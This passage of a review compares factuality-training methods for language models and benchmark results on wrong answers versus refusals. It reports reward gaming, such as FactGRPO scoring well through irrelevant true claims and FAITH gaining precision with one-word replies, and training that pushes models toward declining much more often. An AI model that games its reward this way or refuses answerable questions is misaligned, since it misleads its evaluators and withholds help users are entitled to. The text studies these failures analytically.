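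Models under pressure kept their correct answers more often when the score was high. Xu and colleagues took facts that four models had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. When simulated speakers introduced a wrong alternative, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 points on the low-scoring ones. Asking the models to reconsider their answers reduced the losses in nearly every setting, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased them.

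However, this does not solve the problem of repeated errors. The test included only facts that the models got right, and computing the score requires the correct answers to all the questions, so a user who could compute it would not need it. Checking only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other might expose some misconceptions, but false answers can also be consistent.

### Turning selected samples into training data

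As with power sampling, a developer can do the selection once, during training, so that a single ordinary answer inherits it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each training question.
2. Score them, for instance against a reference answer or by checking their claims with a web search.
3. Pair a high-scoring response $y^+$ with a low-scoring response $y^-$ to the same question.
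4. Train the model to raise the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to do the last step. Let $p$ be the model before training, $q$ the model being trained, and $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$ the weight that training has put on a response so far. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{w(y^-)}{w(y^+)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred response gains weight relative to the rejected one, so DPO learns a reweighting of the model's own answers.

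Selecting an answer when a question is asked affects only that question. Training on selected answers changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so it carries over whatever the preferred responses had in common. Ideally, the model learns to choose the better-supported answer, but it could also learn to give shorter answers, use a different format or refuse more often.

Researchers have tried different rules for scoring responses for training. FLAME ranks responses by the share of their claims that a checker finds supported, then trains on pairs of them with DPO. FactAlign instead labels each response individually as good or bad, depending on whether its factual score exceeds the model's own average.

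KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above two thirds.

Most of the reward in FactGRPO comes from $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in a response and $S$ is the number supported. A response with one true claim scores 0.5, while one with ten true claims and one false claim scores 0.83. A long answer containing a falsehood can therefore score higher than a short answer without any.

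In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each training question, counted how many matched the reference answer, and computed their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. They classified a fact as known if at least one answer matched, and the model as consistent if the entropy was zero. They described this classification in words in the prompt and trained the model with a reward of one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty of up to two points based on the classification.

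As Dong and colleagues write the formula, the bonus depends only on the question's state, so every answer to a question gets the same bonus and it cancels out. In theory, only the point for correctness can then affect which answer the model learns to prefer.

### Five training methods on one base model

The original studies of these five methods each used their own base model, questions and measure of success. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged greedily decoded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and a single claim verifier checked longer responses against web search results.

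The table gives percentages of all questions. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the right and declined ones.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Declined | Wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 10.8 | 47.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 46.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 11.1 | 45.4 |
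| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 12.4 | 47.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 80.1 |

No method improved significantly on the base model on either test. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and gave many more false answers than the base model. FactGRPO lost about 18 points but gave somewhat fewer false answers, because it declined over a third of the questions. On SimpleQA, by contrast, FactGRPO gave 380 more wrong answers per thousand questions and only 18 more right ones.

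FLAME raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, entirely by declining more often. Wrong answers fell from 154 to 117, and right answers fell from 34 to 32. This is an improvement for a user who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods. Declining the same number of attempted questions at random would have lost about seven right answers instead of two, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

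The longer responses show how a training reward or a measure of factuality can mislead. FAITH had the highest precision (the share of claims that are supported) on biographies because it had learned to reply in a word or a sentence. Its average biography contained 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the base model. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt, and its reward gives such claims full credit. After removing irrelevant claims, Amatya and colleagues found a small but significant gain for FactGRPO on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

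Most of the change came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers. The later stage, which uses the scores or pairs, changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points. FAITH's examples were short reference answers with no refusals, which would explain why the model never declined a SimpleQA question.

Attempts to repeat the published experiments in their original set-ups also fell short of the published results. FAITH's average gain was 0.33 points instead of the reported 1.20. FactAlign reported a gain of 24.8 points, but retraining it without part of the original data produced a loss of 2.6. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its base model. FLAME's factual gain was reproduced, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness did not hold up.

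The study trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, by adjusting a small set of added parameters. It trained FactGRPO for a tenth of the published number of steps and ran FAITH without the retrieval component that corrects its answers. The results are therefore strong evidence that the published gains don't carry over easily, but weaker evidence about what the methods could do at full scale.

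The measurements were also not fully reliable. Changing the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels for some models, although the two large losses remained. In a human check of 300 claims, the verifier was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it undercounts true claims.

### Training a model to check before it answers

One can also train a model to recognise when it should decline to answer, rather than training it on better answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do I Really Know?* with a method called VeriFY. For each of about 87,000 trivia questions, they had the model answer, then answer a related question without seeing its first reply, and then answer the original question again. A larger model wrote the related question and judged whether the two answers to the original agreed. Each training example ended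 with the answer if the two agreed and with a refusal otherwise.

Training on these examples could teach the model to repeat its own mistakes, so the best versions of VeriFY leave false answers in the text but don't reward the model for reproducing them. After training, the model writes out the check before its final reply.

The table gives TriviaQA results, in per cent, for one of these versions and two alternatives. Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. With the sampling method, the model declines when several samples disagree.

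| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Untrained | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| | Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| | Sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| | Refusal training | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| | Sampling | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| | VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

None of the methods gave more right answers than the untrained model. VeriFY had the best trade-off, removing 5.2 wrong answers for each right answer lost with Gemma and 1.2 with Llama. Refusal training removed 1.2 with Gemma and 0.5 with Llama. These ratios somewhat favor methods that decline fewer questions, because the first refusals are usually the easiest to get right. With Gemma, though, VeriFY gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than sampling did.

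VeriFY's advantage over sampling was smaller on questions unlike those in training. On three other sets of questions, Gemma's combined score for avoiding errors and keeping right answers ranged from 0.9 points lower with VeriFY than with sampling to 1.4 points higher. But VeriFY saves the computation needed to draw several samples.

The model seems to have learned partly about its own knowledge. Gemma declined to answer 1.5% of the questions after Altinisik and colleagues trained it on examples generated by a Qwen model, compared with 15.3% after training on its own examples.

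VeriFY probably shares the main weakness of semantic entropy. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the first answer was right and the check agreed with it, or if the answer was wrong and the check disagreed. This gave the model a clean signal but removed every false answer that survived the check, so the model was never trained on the errors that are hardest to detect.

### How current models trade errors against refusals

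The independent testing company Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off on current models. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, covers facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

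A newer model can answer more questions correctly without getting better at withholding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the questions, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But it gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points as a share of all questions, so the net score stayed level.

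The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, improved on both counts. At its highest setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models had come to answer correctly. It is therefore wrong on about 12% and declines or partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time.

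Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious than Fable. It gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, tied with Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest rate on the benchmark, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Since its net score is no higher than Fable's, it is right on at most about 69%. Carbon therefore gives at most a third as many wrong answers as Fable, and at least ten fewer right answers per hundred questions.

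A low rate of this kind is weak evidence of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, for example, is small enough to run on a phone and ranks third, at 8%.
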